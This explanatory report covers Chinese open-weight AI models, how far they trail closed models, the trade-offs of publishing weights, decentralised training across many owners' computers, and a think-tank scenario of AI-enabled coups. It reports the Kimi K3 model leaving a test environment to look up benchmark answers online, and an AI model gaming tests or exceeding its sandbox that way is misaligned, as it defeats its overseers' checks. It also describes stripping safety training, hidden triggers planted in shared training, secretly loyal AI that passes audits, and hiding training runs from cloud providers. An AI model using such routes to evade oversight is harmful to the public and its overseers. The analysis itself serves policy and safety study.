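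Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter in July, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, reports that Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one week of November, or about 17 trillion a day. The same article puts China's own use at more than 500 trillion tokens a day. OpenRouter is therefore a small sample, and it is an unusual one because its users are mostly programmers who compare prices.

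Other organisations adapt the models to their own needs. BOE, which makes display panels, built a model for its factories from Chinese open-weight models and its own production data. AI Singapore used Alibaba's Qwen to make a model for Southeast Asian languages.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, the number of months between the release of an open-weight model and that of the first closed model to score at least as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index, about level with GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was not close to the best closed model despite the short lag.

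| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The best open-weight models on an index of many tests | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same index, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI (2026), tests from April | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a combined measure of ability | About 8 months |
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking ability, in internal tests | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
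| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) figures come from its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its researchers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The researchers also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. The researchers put less weight on this result because they had few such networks.

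These estimates all rely on past results, so a sudden jump by a closed model takes time to show up in them. AISI recorded two of its largest jumps ever in April, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its estimate of the lag could not predict when open-weight models would match them. K3 did not match them; *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models at hacking.

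K3.1 Pro came much closer, at least on general tests. In October it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote that no open-weight model had done so well against the frontier. The gap was much larger on the harder tests that Artificial Analysis introduced a few days later. Models may look more alike on older tests because developers have had time to prepare for them, or because the best models have little room left to improve on them.

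The lag in general ability grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, and K3.1 Pro has probably reduced it since. The lag in hacking narrowed between 2025 and the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's October figure does not show that the hacking lag has widened again, because Epoch AI used different tests and K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public.

### Computing power and distillation

Chinese developers have less computing power than their American rivals. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it could not serve them all. The company has partly made up for its limited computing power with better design, and estimates that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its training as its predecessor, K2. The White House has accused Moonshot of also using Nvidia chips that American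 law bars it from having.

More computing power would probably help a great deal. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model to carry out tasks. Moonshot closed most of the gap with Opus 5.5 in three months without building a new model from scratch.

Chinese developers may also have learned from their competitors' models through distillation. A developer sends a closed model, the teacher, a large number of prompts and saves the answers. It throws out the bad ones and trains its own model, the student, to give the rest. Training reduces the quantity

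loss = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

Here *x* is the prompt, *yₜ* is the token at position *t* in the teacher's answer, and *p* is the probability the student assigns to that token given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token adds 1.39 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.25, and 0.69 if the probability is 0.5. After training on enough examples, the student tends to answer as the teacher would, even on prompts that were not in the training set.

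American officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, which means training its own models on their answers. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Moonshot's K3 was so much weaker at writing cyberattacks than at most other work. A distilled model can only copy answers that the original model gives, and Anthropic's filters block most requests for attacks. The explanation is plausible but unproven. Even if it is right, the weakness did not last. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 scored 33.3% and the later K3.1 Pro scored 81%.

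A developer that relies on distillation cannot start until the model it copies is available, so it will usually be some months behind. American developers could lengthen the delay by keeping their best models for selected partners or their own staff, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or by getting better at detecting accounts that collect answers in bulk. Holding models back would lose them sales and do little to slow a Chinese developer that could make the same progress by itself.

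### Why Chinese developers publish, and whether they will stop

Publishing a model's weights lets a company that is short of chips rely on other companies' chips to run the model for users. Krywko points out that outside hosts can bring K3 to many more customers than Moonshot could serve. The developer still earns money from its own API, and with K3 it can also negotiate payment from large hosts. People's Daily also lists agents and fine-tuning services as sources of income. Lesser-known companies have more need to win over foreign customers, and publishing helps because customers who may not want to send their data to China can run the model on their own machines.

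These reasons would weaken if a Chinese developer took the lead and had enough chips to serve everyone. It could then charge more by keeping the weights private, as the American leaders do.

Some developers have already become more careful. Moonshot sold access to K3 and K3.1 Pro for more than a week before publishing the weights. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then opened its API, and then published the weights. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training.

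China's government still appears to support the publication of open-weight models. State media present them as a Chinese gift to developing countries, and in late November People's Daily praised the release of K3.1 Pro. A national standards committee has asked developers and open-source communities to agree rules on disclosing risks and prohibited uses, which falls far short of a ban. But the government could change its position quickly, especially if officials came to see a model as a weapon or as an advantage worth keeping.

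### Has openness spread power?

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted one download per user per day. For most comparisons, they excluded models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody is using.

They measured concentration partly with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares. Ten developers with 10% each give 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. One developer with 60% and four with 10% each give 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.4, and a monopoly gives 1.

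Concentration was highest before late 2022, with Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounting for 40–60% of downloads. It then fell sharply as thousands of hobbyists made and shared their own versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. In 2025 concentration began to rise again. DeepSeek and Qwen took 14% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025, and China's share reached 17.1%, ahead of America's 15.8%.

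Longpre and colleagues also found a new group of intermediaries, which compress other developers' models or convert them to run on particular machines. Three of them accounted for more than 22% of downloads. The ranking assigns each download to whoever uploaded the file, so a compressed copy of Qwen counts towards the intermediary, and the 14% figure for DeepSeek and Alibaba understates their importance. The intermediaries have some influence over which models are easy to use, but little power, since anyone with the original weights can make another compressed copy.

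More people can therefore adapt a model than before, but the models they adapt increasingly come from a few Chinese companies. Users also know less about the data used to train the models they download. Models whose developers disclosed and shared their training data made up 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 but only about 39% in 2025.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. A hobbyist who tries a model once counts as much as a company that downloads it once and serves a million customers. The totals also depend heavily on the counting method. Chinese officials report more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese models, several times what Longpre and colleagues counted for all models on Hugging Face over five years. Xinhua puts the Chinese share of recent Hugging Face downloads at 41%.

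### What a developer gives up

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, while a developer that keeps its model closed can still publish it later. The table shows what happens to five of a host's powers once other people have copies of the model.

| Power | While the developer hosts the model | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | It can see requests and look for abuse | It can only study versions that people share publicly |
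| Rate limits | It can cap what each account does | Only the user's hardware sets a limit |
| Updated safeguards | It can repair the filters for everyone at once | It can offer a corrected version, which users may ignore |
| Revocation | It can close an abuser's account | It can sue, if it finds out who the abuser is |
| Withdrawal | It can switch the model off | It can remove the official download, but existing copies still work |

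Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so some safeguards are part of the weights, but these are easy to remove. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200, and others who did the same to a model with only about a hundred examples. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals of hacking tasks by asking again, without retraining the model. Only one person needs the skill to remove a safeguard, because everyone else can download the altered version.

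Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. It is hard to retrain a model to know something it never learned, though a user can still put the missing information in the prompt. Removing only part of the material can have only a limited effect, as it did with Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. The published version solved 81% of the tasks in the company's exploit test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. The upgrade would have raised the score by 57 points, and the cuts reduced that gain by about 10.

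In August, K3 got out of a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Its weights had already been public for days or weeks, so Moonshot could not suspend it for everyone while its engineers investigated, as it could have done with a hosted model. The company could only try to improve the next version.

The same loss of control also protects honest users. Moonshot cannot retire downloaded copies of K3 at two weeks' notice, replace them with a version that has a colder tone, or shut them down in response to a letter from an American official. AISI, which is more concerned about misuse than most, lists this protection among the benefits of open-weight models.

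### A fixed limit or a case-by-case judgement

Toh and Jain would ban publishing the weights of the most capable models. They propose three tiers: models for learning, which anyone could download; models for research and business, with stricter conditions as ability rises; and frontier models, which only vetted organisations could use, through a controlled interface. Each model would go into the highest tier that any of four criteria indicates: its ability, how independently it can act, how serious the consequences are in its field, and what it is for and how safe it has proved. They would prefer independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers. K3 would probably belong in the top tier, since Moonshot advertises it for long programming jobs with little supervision.

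They mainly argue that tests before release cover only the original model. Other people will retrain it, merge it with other models and connect it to tools, and nobody has to test the results. This hardly matters for a weak model, but the worst version of a frontier model could do serious damage.

The rule only works if nearly every country with a capable developer enforces it. If the United States adopted it and China did not, Americans could not publish frontier weights but could still download K3.1 Pro. The rule would remove the American alternatives and leave the risk largely in place. Toh and Jain hope for an international standards body like the one for internet protocols. But companies follow internet standards because their products would not work together otherwise, and a company that profits from publishing weights has no similar reason to stop. The rule would also give officials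 or a few companies the final say over who may use frontier AI, and the secrecy of the American partner lists shows how that can go wrong.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers judge each release separately. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in being allowed to publish its weights. It relies on marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools. By this reasoning, if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere, withholding the weights deprives everyone else of the benefits without protecting anyone.

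Under the framework, a developer retrains its model and removes its safeguards to make it as dangerous as a well-equipped attacker could, then compares the result with existing open and closed models. It should set a lower limit for dangerous abilities than the developer of a hosted model would, because it cannot intervene after release, and it should consider how well society can defend itself. The developer publishes the model if the risk is broadly acceptable and withholds it if the risk is unacceptable. If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, it releases the model in stages or to approved users, as Z.ai did at first with GLM-5.3.

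Under this method, developers can approve a series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one. Suppose each new model makes a certain kind of attack 5% more likely to succeed than the best model already available. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release changes little. After ten releases the attack is 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times as likely to succeed, though nobody decided to accept a 63% increase. Moonshot could easily make this argument from its own figures, since its 81% on the exploit test is below the 85.7% it measured for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone could already download. Tse and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask developers to review the total from time to time, but set no limit on it.

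A developer can also understate the risk of releasing a model's weights by comparing the model with a closed one that could do the same harm. The closed model is not really available to a criminal if its provider blocks harmful requests and closes suspicious accounts. The fairest comparison is with what people can get without those safeguards, which may be much weaker than a model near the frontier.

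Although they start from different positions, both proposals favour publishing weaker models and restricting the most dangerous ones. Toh and Jain's rule would be the safer of the two if everyone obeyed it. The framework has a better chance of influencing the companies that currently publish the strongest models, because one of them helped write it. It would be more convincing if developers measured each release against the tools available on a fixed date, so that earlier increases did not become part of the baseline, and if someone other than the developer checked the result.

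### Having a copy, running it and making the next one

People who say open weights put AI in everyone's hands often treat three different abilities as one. The easiest is having a copy of the weights. K3 fits on an ordinary large hard drive, and a fast home connection can download it in about three hours. A stored copy only protects its owner against losing the model.

Running K3 for one organisation takes at least one expensive server. Running it cheaply for millions of people takes a data centre and enough customers to keep it busy, especially since K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token and therefore needs very large batches. Even Moonshot could not meet the demand for its own model. The typical Hugging Face user has far less computing power. In 2025 the mean downloaded model had 20.8 billion weights, but the median had only 406 million. A few users with powerful machines raised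 the mean, while most users downloaded models thousands of times smaller than K3.

Governments can also put pressure on data centres more easily than on people who keep copies of a model on their own hard drives. But customers whose American host had to stop offering K3.1 Pro could look for a foreign host, an option that Fable 5's customers did not have in June.

Training a successor is the hardest of the three. The weights give an outsider a very good start, and in principle another company could have done the extra training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro. But that training covered tasks from hundreds of fields at once, and Moonshot needed the computing power, test environments and staff to do it. AI Singapore could adapt Qwen to its region's languages because Alibaba had already trained the underlying model on 36 trillion tokens. If Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all stopped publishing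 weights, AI Singapore would still have its current model, but it would need another developer's weights, or far more computing power of its own, to keep up with the frontier.

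## Training a model across many owners' computers

AI Singapore could not afford to train a frontier model alone, but universities, companies and hobbyists might be able to train one together by pooling their computers over the internet. They would share the fixed cost of training, and no single firm would own the hardware. Several groups have trained small and medium-sized models this way since 2024. The largest of these training runs used roughly a thousandth of the computing power used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025.

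### Why the chips are usually close together

In ordinary training, each group of chips has a copy of the model and its own share of the data. The group works through a small batch, calculates how the weights should change and exchanges the result with every other group, so that all the copies make the same update. Chips may repeat these steps several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

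Data centres have the fast links needed to train a model across many chips. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) put the speed at hundreds of gigabytes a second between chips in one server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers. Internet connections typically carry hundreds of megabits a second, thousands of times slower than the links inside a server.

Slow links can leave chips idle for most of a training run. In an example from Kryś, Sharma and Egan's *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a batch takes 4 seconds to process and the exchange over the internet takes 60 seconds, so the chips work for 4 seconds out of every 64, or 6.25% of the time. The problem is worse for larger models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion weights, in the ordinary way over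 home connections would take about 5,000 years.

### DiLoCo, step by step

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed that sites should exchange updates far less often. The name stands for "distributed low-communication". A round of training has four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, *θ*.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for *H* steps, without contacting the others.
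3. Site *i* subtracts its new weights, *θᵢ*, from *θ* and sends the difference.
4. A second procedure, the outer optimiser, averages the differences and uses the average to update *θ*. Every site receives the new weights and starts the next round.

With *k* sites, the update rule is

Δ = (1/*k*) Σ (*θ* − *θᵢ*)

new *θ* = OuterOpt(*θ*, Δ)

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and four sites finish the round with 0.46, 0.44, 0.48 and 0.42. The differences are 0.04, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.08, and their average, Δ, is 0.05. The simplest outer optimiser subtracts Δ from 0.50 and gets 0.45, the average of the four results. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, so a weight that keeps moving in one direction moves faster.

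They tested the method with eight sites and *H* = 500 on a model with 150 million weights. The model's perplexity, which measures its uncertainty about the next token, was 15.02 (lower is better). An ordinary run that used the same data and computing power but exchanged updates at every step reached 15.30. Their largest model had only 400 million weights, so the experiments did not show whether the method would work at a useful size.

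A model with 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes. A site that sends that much every 500 steps averages 40 megabytes a step. In the example from Kryś and colleagues, exchanging updates every 500 steps would keep the chips busy 97% of the time.

The site still has to send all 20 gigabytes at the end of the round, which the average doesn't show. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second needs about 44 minutes for that, longer than the 33 minutes it takes to run 500 steps of 4 seconds each. Later methods therefore also compress the differences. One of them, SparseLoCo, sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, using 14 bits for each. That reduces the 20 gigabytes to about 270 megabytes, which the same connection can upload in 36 seconds. The site saves what it left out and adds nearly all of it to the next round's differences.

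DiLoCo also gets less efficient as more sites join. Epoch AI estimates from a follow-up study that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power, and that 10,000 sites might need six times as much computing as a single data centre to get the same result. But Kryś and colleagues cite the same study's finding that the method works better as models grow. Nobody has yet tested either trend at frontier scale.

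### The main runs

The table lists the main runs that trained a model from scratch. The total number of operations is roughly 6 × weights × tokens, because for each token, each weight takes about two operations to make a prediction and four to work out the correction.

| Model and developer | Weights | Training tokens | Operations | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 sites with 112 H100 chips |
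| Consilience, Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 participants; each round used updates from up to 20 |
| Orion-100B, Macrocosmos | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100 chips in five American data centres |
| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards |

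Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained INTELLECT-1 on computers across several continents. For INTELLECT-2, it started from Alibaba's finished QwQ-32B and used more than 800 machines for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training favours the attempts that score well. This suits slow connections because most machines only generate attempts and send back text. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-2 seemed to do slightly worse than QwQ-32B, for unclear reasons. Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting. Epoch AI thinks the company's success prepares the way for larger runs over the internet, but also suggests that a developer with access to one big cluster will prefer to use that.

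*Democratizing AI* describes Nous Research's own methods for compressing what participants exchange. An early version of the company's Consilience model scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets about 25%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%.

Covenant-72B was a big improvement on earlier models trained across many owners' computers. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent only about 70 seconds exchanging updates. The model scored 67.1%, just above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. The comparison slightly favours Covenant-72B, because LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and Covenant AI had newer data and methods. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, *ImportAI 449* (2026), that people would have been pleased with the model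 in 2023 or 2024 but that it was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

Anyone could join the Covenant run without approval, but each participant had to hold the whole model, which took a server with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz estimates that renting such a server costs about $50 an hour and objects that this requirement excludes almost everyone. His company, Macrocosmos, instead splits the model into stages. One machine runs the first few layers and passes its results to a machine with the next few, so each needs only one ordinary data-centre chip, at about $1.25 an hour. The machines have to exchange data constantly, which Macrocosmos made practical by compressing each message from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes.

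Orion-100B was trained at about 65% of the speed possible in a comparable data centre. It is the largest model in the table, but Macrocosmos stopped the training after about two days to save money, when the model had been trained on a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B. The training showed that the system runs, but it did not produce a useful model.

Pluralis also splits its models into stages and has gone furthest in using people's own machines. It trained an earlier model with more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics cards. Its 2026 run lasted 40 days, during which machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run still got 63% as much training out of its chips as a data centre would have, and the model learned almost as well as one trained in the ordinary way. The model had 8.6 billion weights, less than an eighth as many as Covenant-72B.

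### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train frontier models such as Grok 4. Their computing power had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both rates continued, the gap would close around the middle of 2031.

The main assumption is that people will keep contributing more computers. Epoch AI used two earlier networks for comparison. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same amount could pay for an AI site capable of a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concluded that decentralised training networks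 could keep growing rapidly for another three to six years but would probably not catch up with frontier training runs this decade. Bitcoin seems the weaker comparison, because its miners earn a currency they can sell immediately, while the owners of a new model still have to find customers.

Growth in 2026 looks slower than the projection. At 20-fold a year, somebody should have completed a run of about 10²⁵ operations by now, but Covenant-72B used a twentieth of that. In April, a company blog post, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), described plans for a far larger model on the part of the Bittensor network that had hosted Covenant-72B. That part has since produced dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which has 10 billion weights.

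In August the Marin project, which began at Stanford, started a much larger open run, training a model with 535 billion weights on 11 large Nvidia systems. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the planned total at 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than five times Covenant-72B's. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the computing, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Marin publishes its code, data recipes and training records as it works, so outsiders can study and copy them, but a successor on the same scale would probably need a similar donation.

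### One company's sites or many owners' computers

In July 2025, Kryś and colleagues proposed separate definitions for "distributed" and "decentralised" training, terms that people often use interchangeably. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites, while in decentralised training, community members supply the computers and no central body coordinates them. By this strict definition, no run has yet been fully decentralised. Orion-100B is closer to distributed training, because one company rented and ran all the chips.

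Distributed training may strengthen the companies that already lead. OpenAI used several data centres to train GPT-4.5, and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5. Their main reason is electricity, because the largest runs may need five gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to get in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how one developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, and calls this "decentralized" too. Epoch AI expects companies to build bigger single sites first.

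The big companies can also adopt any method that volunteers find useful, and they invented some of the best ones. Google staff wrote the original DiLoCo paper and are still improving the method. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version designed to keep working when parts of the system fail. A company with ten data centres and fast private cables will get more out of such a method than ten thousand volunteers on home connections. Better methods for slow connections therefore help volunteers train larger models but may not bring them closer to the frontier.

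### Who controls the finished model

Covenant AI published its model's weights under the Apache licence, which permits almost any use. The people who supplied the chips have no more control over the model than anyone else who downloads it. Covenant AI made the important decisions during training. It chose the data, and when fewer participants joined than it expected, it changed the schedule that sets how fast the model learns.

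The participants worked for payment in cryptocurrency tokens. Covenant ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for AI work and divides the rewards among projects partly according to how investors trade. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, a month after it announced the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling the three-person group that approves changes to the network and of cutting off Covenant's rewards.

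Steeves denied that he could cut off anyone's rewards. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he says he sold some of his holdings in Covenant's projects, and that this changed their rewards just as any other holder's sale would. He did not answer the accusation about the three-person group. Even by his account, people with more tokens have more influence over which projects get paid. The dispute could not remove anyone's access to Covenant-72B, because its weights were already public, but it disrupted the network that might have trained its successor.

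Pluralis wants contributors to own a model together. In its design, each contributor's machine holds one of the model's seven stages, and the machines that direct the work hold no weights. Nobody can download the complete model, so customers would have to pay the network to use it, and the contributors could share the income. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) extends the idea to running a model after training, again without anyone assembling the full weights. If this worked, users would depend on the network as they now depend on a provider, and contributors from every stage would have to cooperate to change the model.

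The 2026 run did not achieve this independence. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that it "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Pluralis decided which machines could join, averaged the weights on its own machines and regularly saved copies of each stage. Pluralis could presumably assemble the whole model from those copies, though no outside contributor could.

### Cheats and coordinators

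Paying strangers to contribute to a training run attracts people who want the money without doing the work, and perhaps some who want to damage the model. When Macrocosmos opened a training run for a 15-billion-weight model to everyone in June 2025, overload and deliberate attacks brought it down almost immediately. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience avoided the problem by accepting only approved participants.

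Covenant AI used a checking system called Gauntlet. A validator program applies a participant's update to the model and measures whether the model's predictions improve. It also compares the improvement on the data assigned to that participant with the improvement on other data. A participant who copied somebody else's update will usually show no more improvement on the assigned data than on other data, and gets a negative score. The system also scales down unusually large updates so that no one participant can dominate the average. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the system used 16.9 of those updates.

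These checks are good at catching idle or careless participants, but they would probably miss someone who did honest work and also trained the model to misbehave in response to a rare phrase, because the update would still improve the model's predictions. The Pentagon said it feared this kind of hidden training from Anthropic, a single supplier it had vetted for 18 months. A customer would have no way to vet 70 anonymous participants.

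Institutions that trust each other still have practical problems. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) points out that their machines are behind different firewalls and run incompatible software that no single operator controls. Someone has to write common software, place new machines where the run needs them and deal with failures. In every large run so far, a company has done this work, which has given it a good deal of power over the run.

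### Stopping a run

That company can also stop the run, as Macrocosmos did with Orion-100B. Governments could put pressure on other parts of the system too. Covenant's participants exchanged updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, an American company, and their eight-chip servers were probably mostly in commercial data centres.

A network without such a centre would be much harder to stop. If some machines disappeared, the rest would reorganise and continue, so officials would have to find enough owners to shut it down, possibly in dozens of countries. Kryś and colleagues call this the "no off-switch" problem and note that developers of decentralised AI recognise it but have no clear solution. The same methods could let one developer hide a large run by dividing it among several cloud companies, each of which would see only a small job. INTELLECT-1's sites trained for about 38 minutes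 between exchanges, so there was little traffic to notice. Cloud companies might detect a run divided this way by sharing information about their customers.

A model can sometimes remain usable after its training run ends. In a DiLoCo run, every participant has a complete copy and can keep the latest version. But if the model is split into stages, a fairly small group could shut it down. If everyone holding one of seven stages left and nobody had a backup, the other six would be useless.

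For now, someone who wants a capable model that no company or government can withdraw would do better to download Kimi K3.1 Pro than to join one of these runs. Decentralised training would matter more if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, because it could then be one of the few remaining sources of new open models.

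## Exclusive access to advanced AI as a route to seizing power

A downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro protects its owner against losing that model, but much less against someone with exclusive access to a far stronger one. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the worst case, in which one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. They considered AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. They thought heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies were the most likely to try.

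### Obedient AI, secretly loyal AI and exclusive access

An institution's leaders could end up with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Forethought describes a hypothetical army that rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival power. The developer trains the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order. This could happen without anyone planning a coup, since a head of state usually has lawful authority over the army and can reasonably ask for equipment that follows orders.

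AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person, working honestly and passing their tests until that person told them to act. An organisation may have thousands of AI workers that all derive from one model, so whoever corrupted that model could control all of them.

Exclusive access is dangerous even if no army or ministry uses AI, because it would give a few people abilities that no one else could match. They could build weapons without human workers who might report them, or plan an ordinary seizure of power better than their opponents could plan to resist it. If the army did use autonomous weapons, these people could also hack into them.

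Forethought expects access to frontier AI to narrow. There may be fewer frontier developers, because costs are rising, the leader may pull ahead, and a government might merge the leading projects. Within each developer, ordinary staff may lose access to dangerous AI capabilities or lose their jobs to AI, while a chief executive can insist on an unrestricted version that nobody monitors. Governments can also restrict access by order, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5 in June.

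### One scenario from start to finish

Forethought describes a chief executive who uses obedient AI to create secretly loyal AI. The table divides the scenario into six steps.

| Step | What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A developer replaces most of its researchers with AI | AI can do the whole job, including work without clear goals |
| 2 | Managers train the AI researchers to follow any legal instruction | Engineers who want stricter limits lose the argument |
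| 3 | The chief executive tells the AI researchers to make the next model secretly loyal | No law forbids it, and nobody who might object notices |
| 4 | That model designs its successors and passes the loyalty on | The loyalty survives retraining, and auditors cannot find it |
| 5 | The armed forces buy weapons that these successors control | The weapons are fully autonomous and numerous, and military tests miss the loyalty |
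| 6 | The chief executive orders a coup | The weapons obey, and nobody else can stop them in time |

Steps 3 and 4 have some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. But reacting to a date is far simpler than judging when to act, deceiving skilled investigators and training a successor to do the same.

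Step 5 is probably the furthest from happening. Armies are cautious about weapons that choose their own targets, though Forethought expects competition between states to reduce that caution. The plotter would not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Step 6 could fail if the developer had not controlled its models' goals, because the weapons might help with the coup and later seize power for themselves.

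A six-step plan like this can fail at any step. If each step had an 80% chance of working once the previous ones had, the whole plan would have about a 26% chance of working. At 50% per step, it would have less than a 2% chance. These numbers are only illustrations. A large lead in AI would improve the odds at several steps at once, because the auditors, the competitors and the army's testers would all be relying on weaker AI than the plotter's.

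### Rulers who no longer need people

Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and his allies in the German army took control of Berlin, but they gave up within days because workers went on strike and many civil servants refused to cooperate. If AI could do all these people's work, their refusal would no longer stop a coup. Exclusive access to AI would then matter far more than it does today, because whoever controlled it would no longer need the cooperation of large numbers of people.

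Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading developer could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of an AI that uses computing power as efficiently as a human brain. The method is a simple division:

copies = computing power available / computing power per copy

Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, so the estimate uses a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The results imply a total of about 10²³ operations a second, enough to run 10 billion copies of the AI if a brain does 10¹³ and 1 million if it does 10¹⁷. AI can also work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times the average American worker's 1,800 or so. The copies would therefore do the work of about 5 million to 50 billion people.

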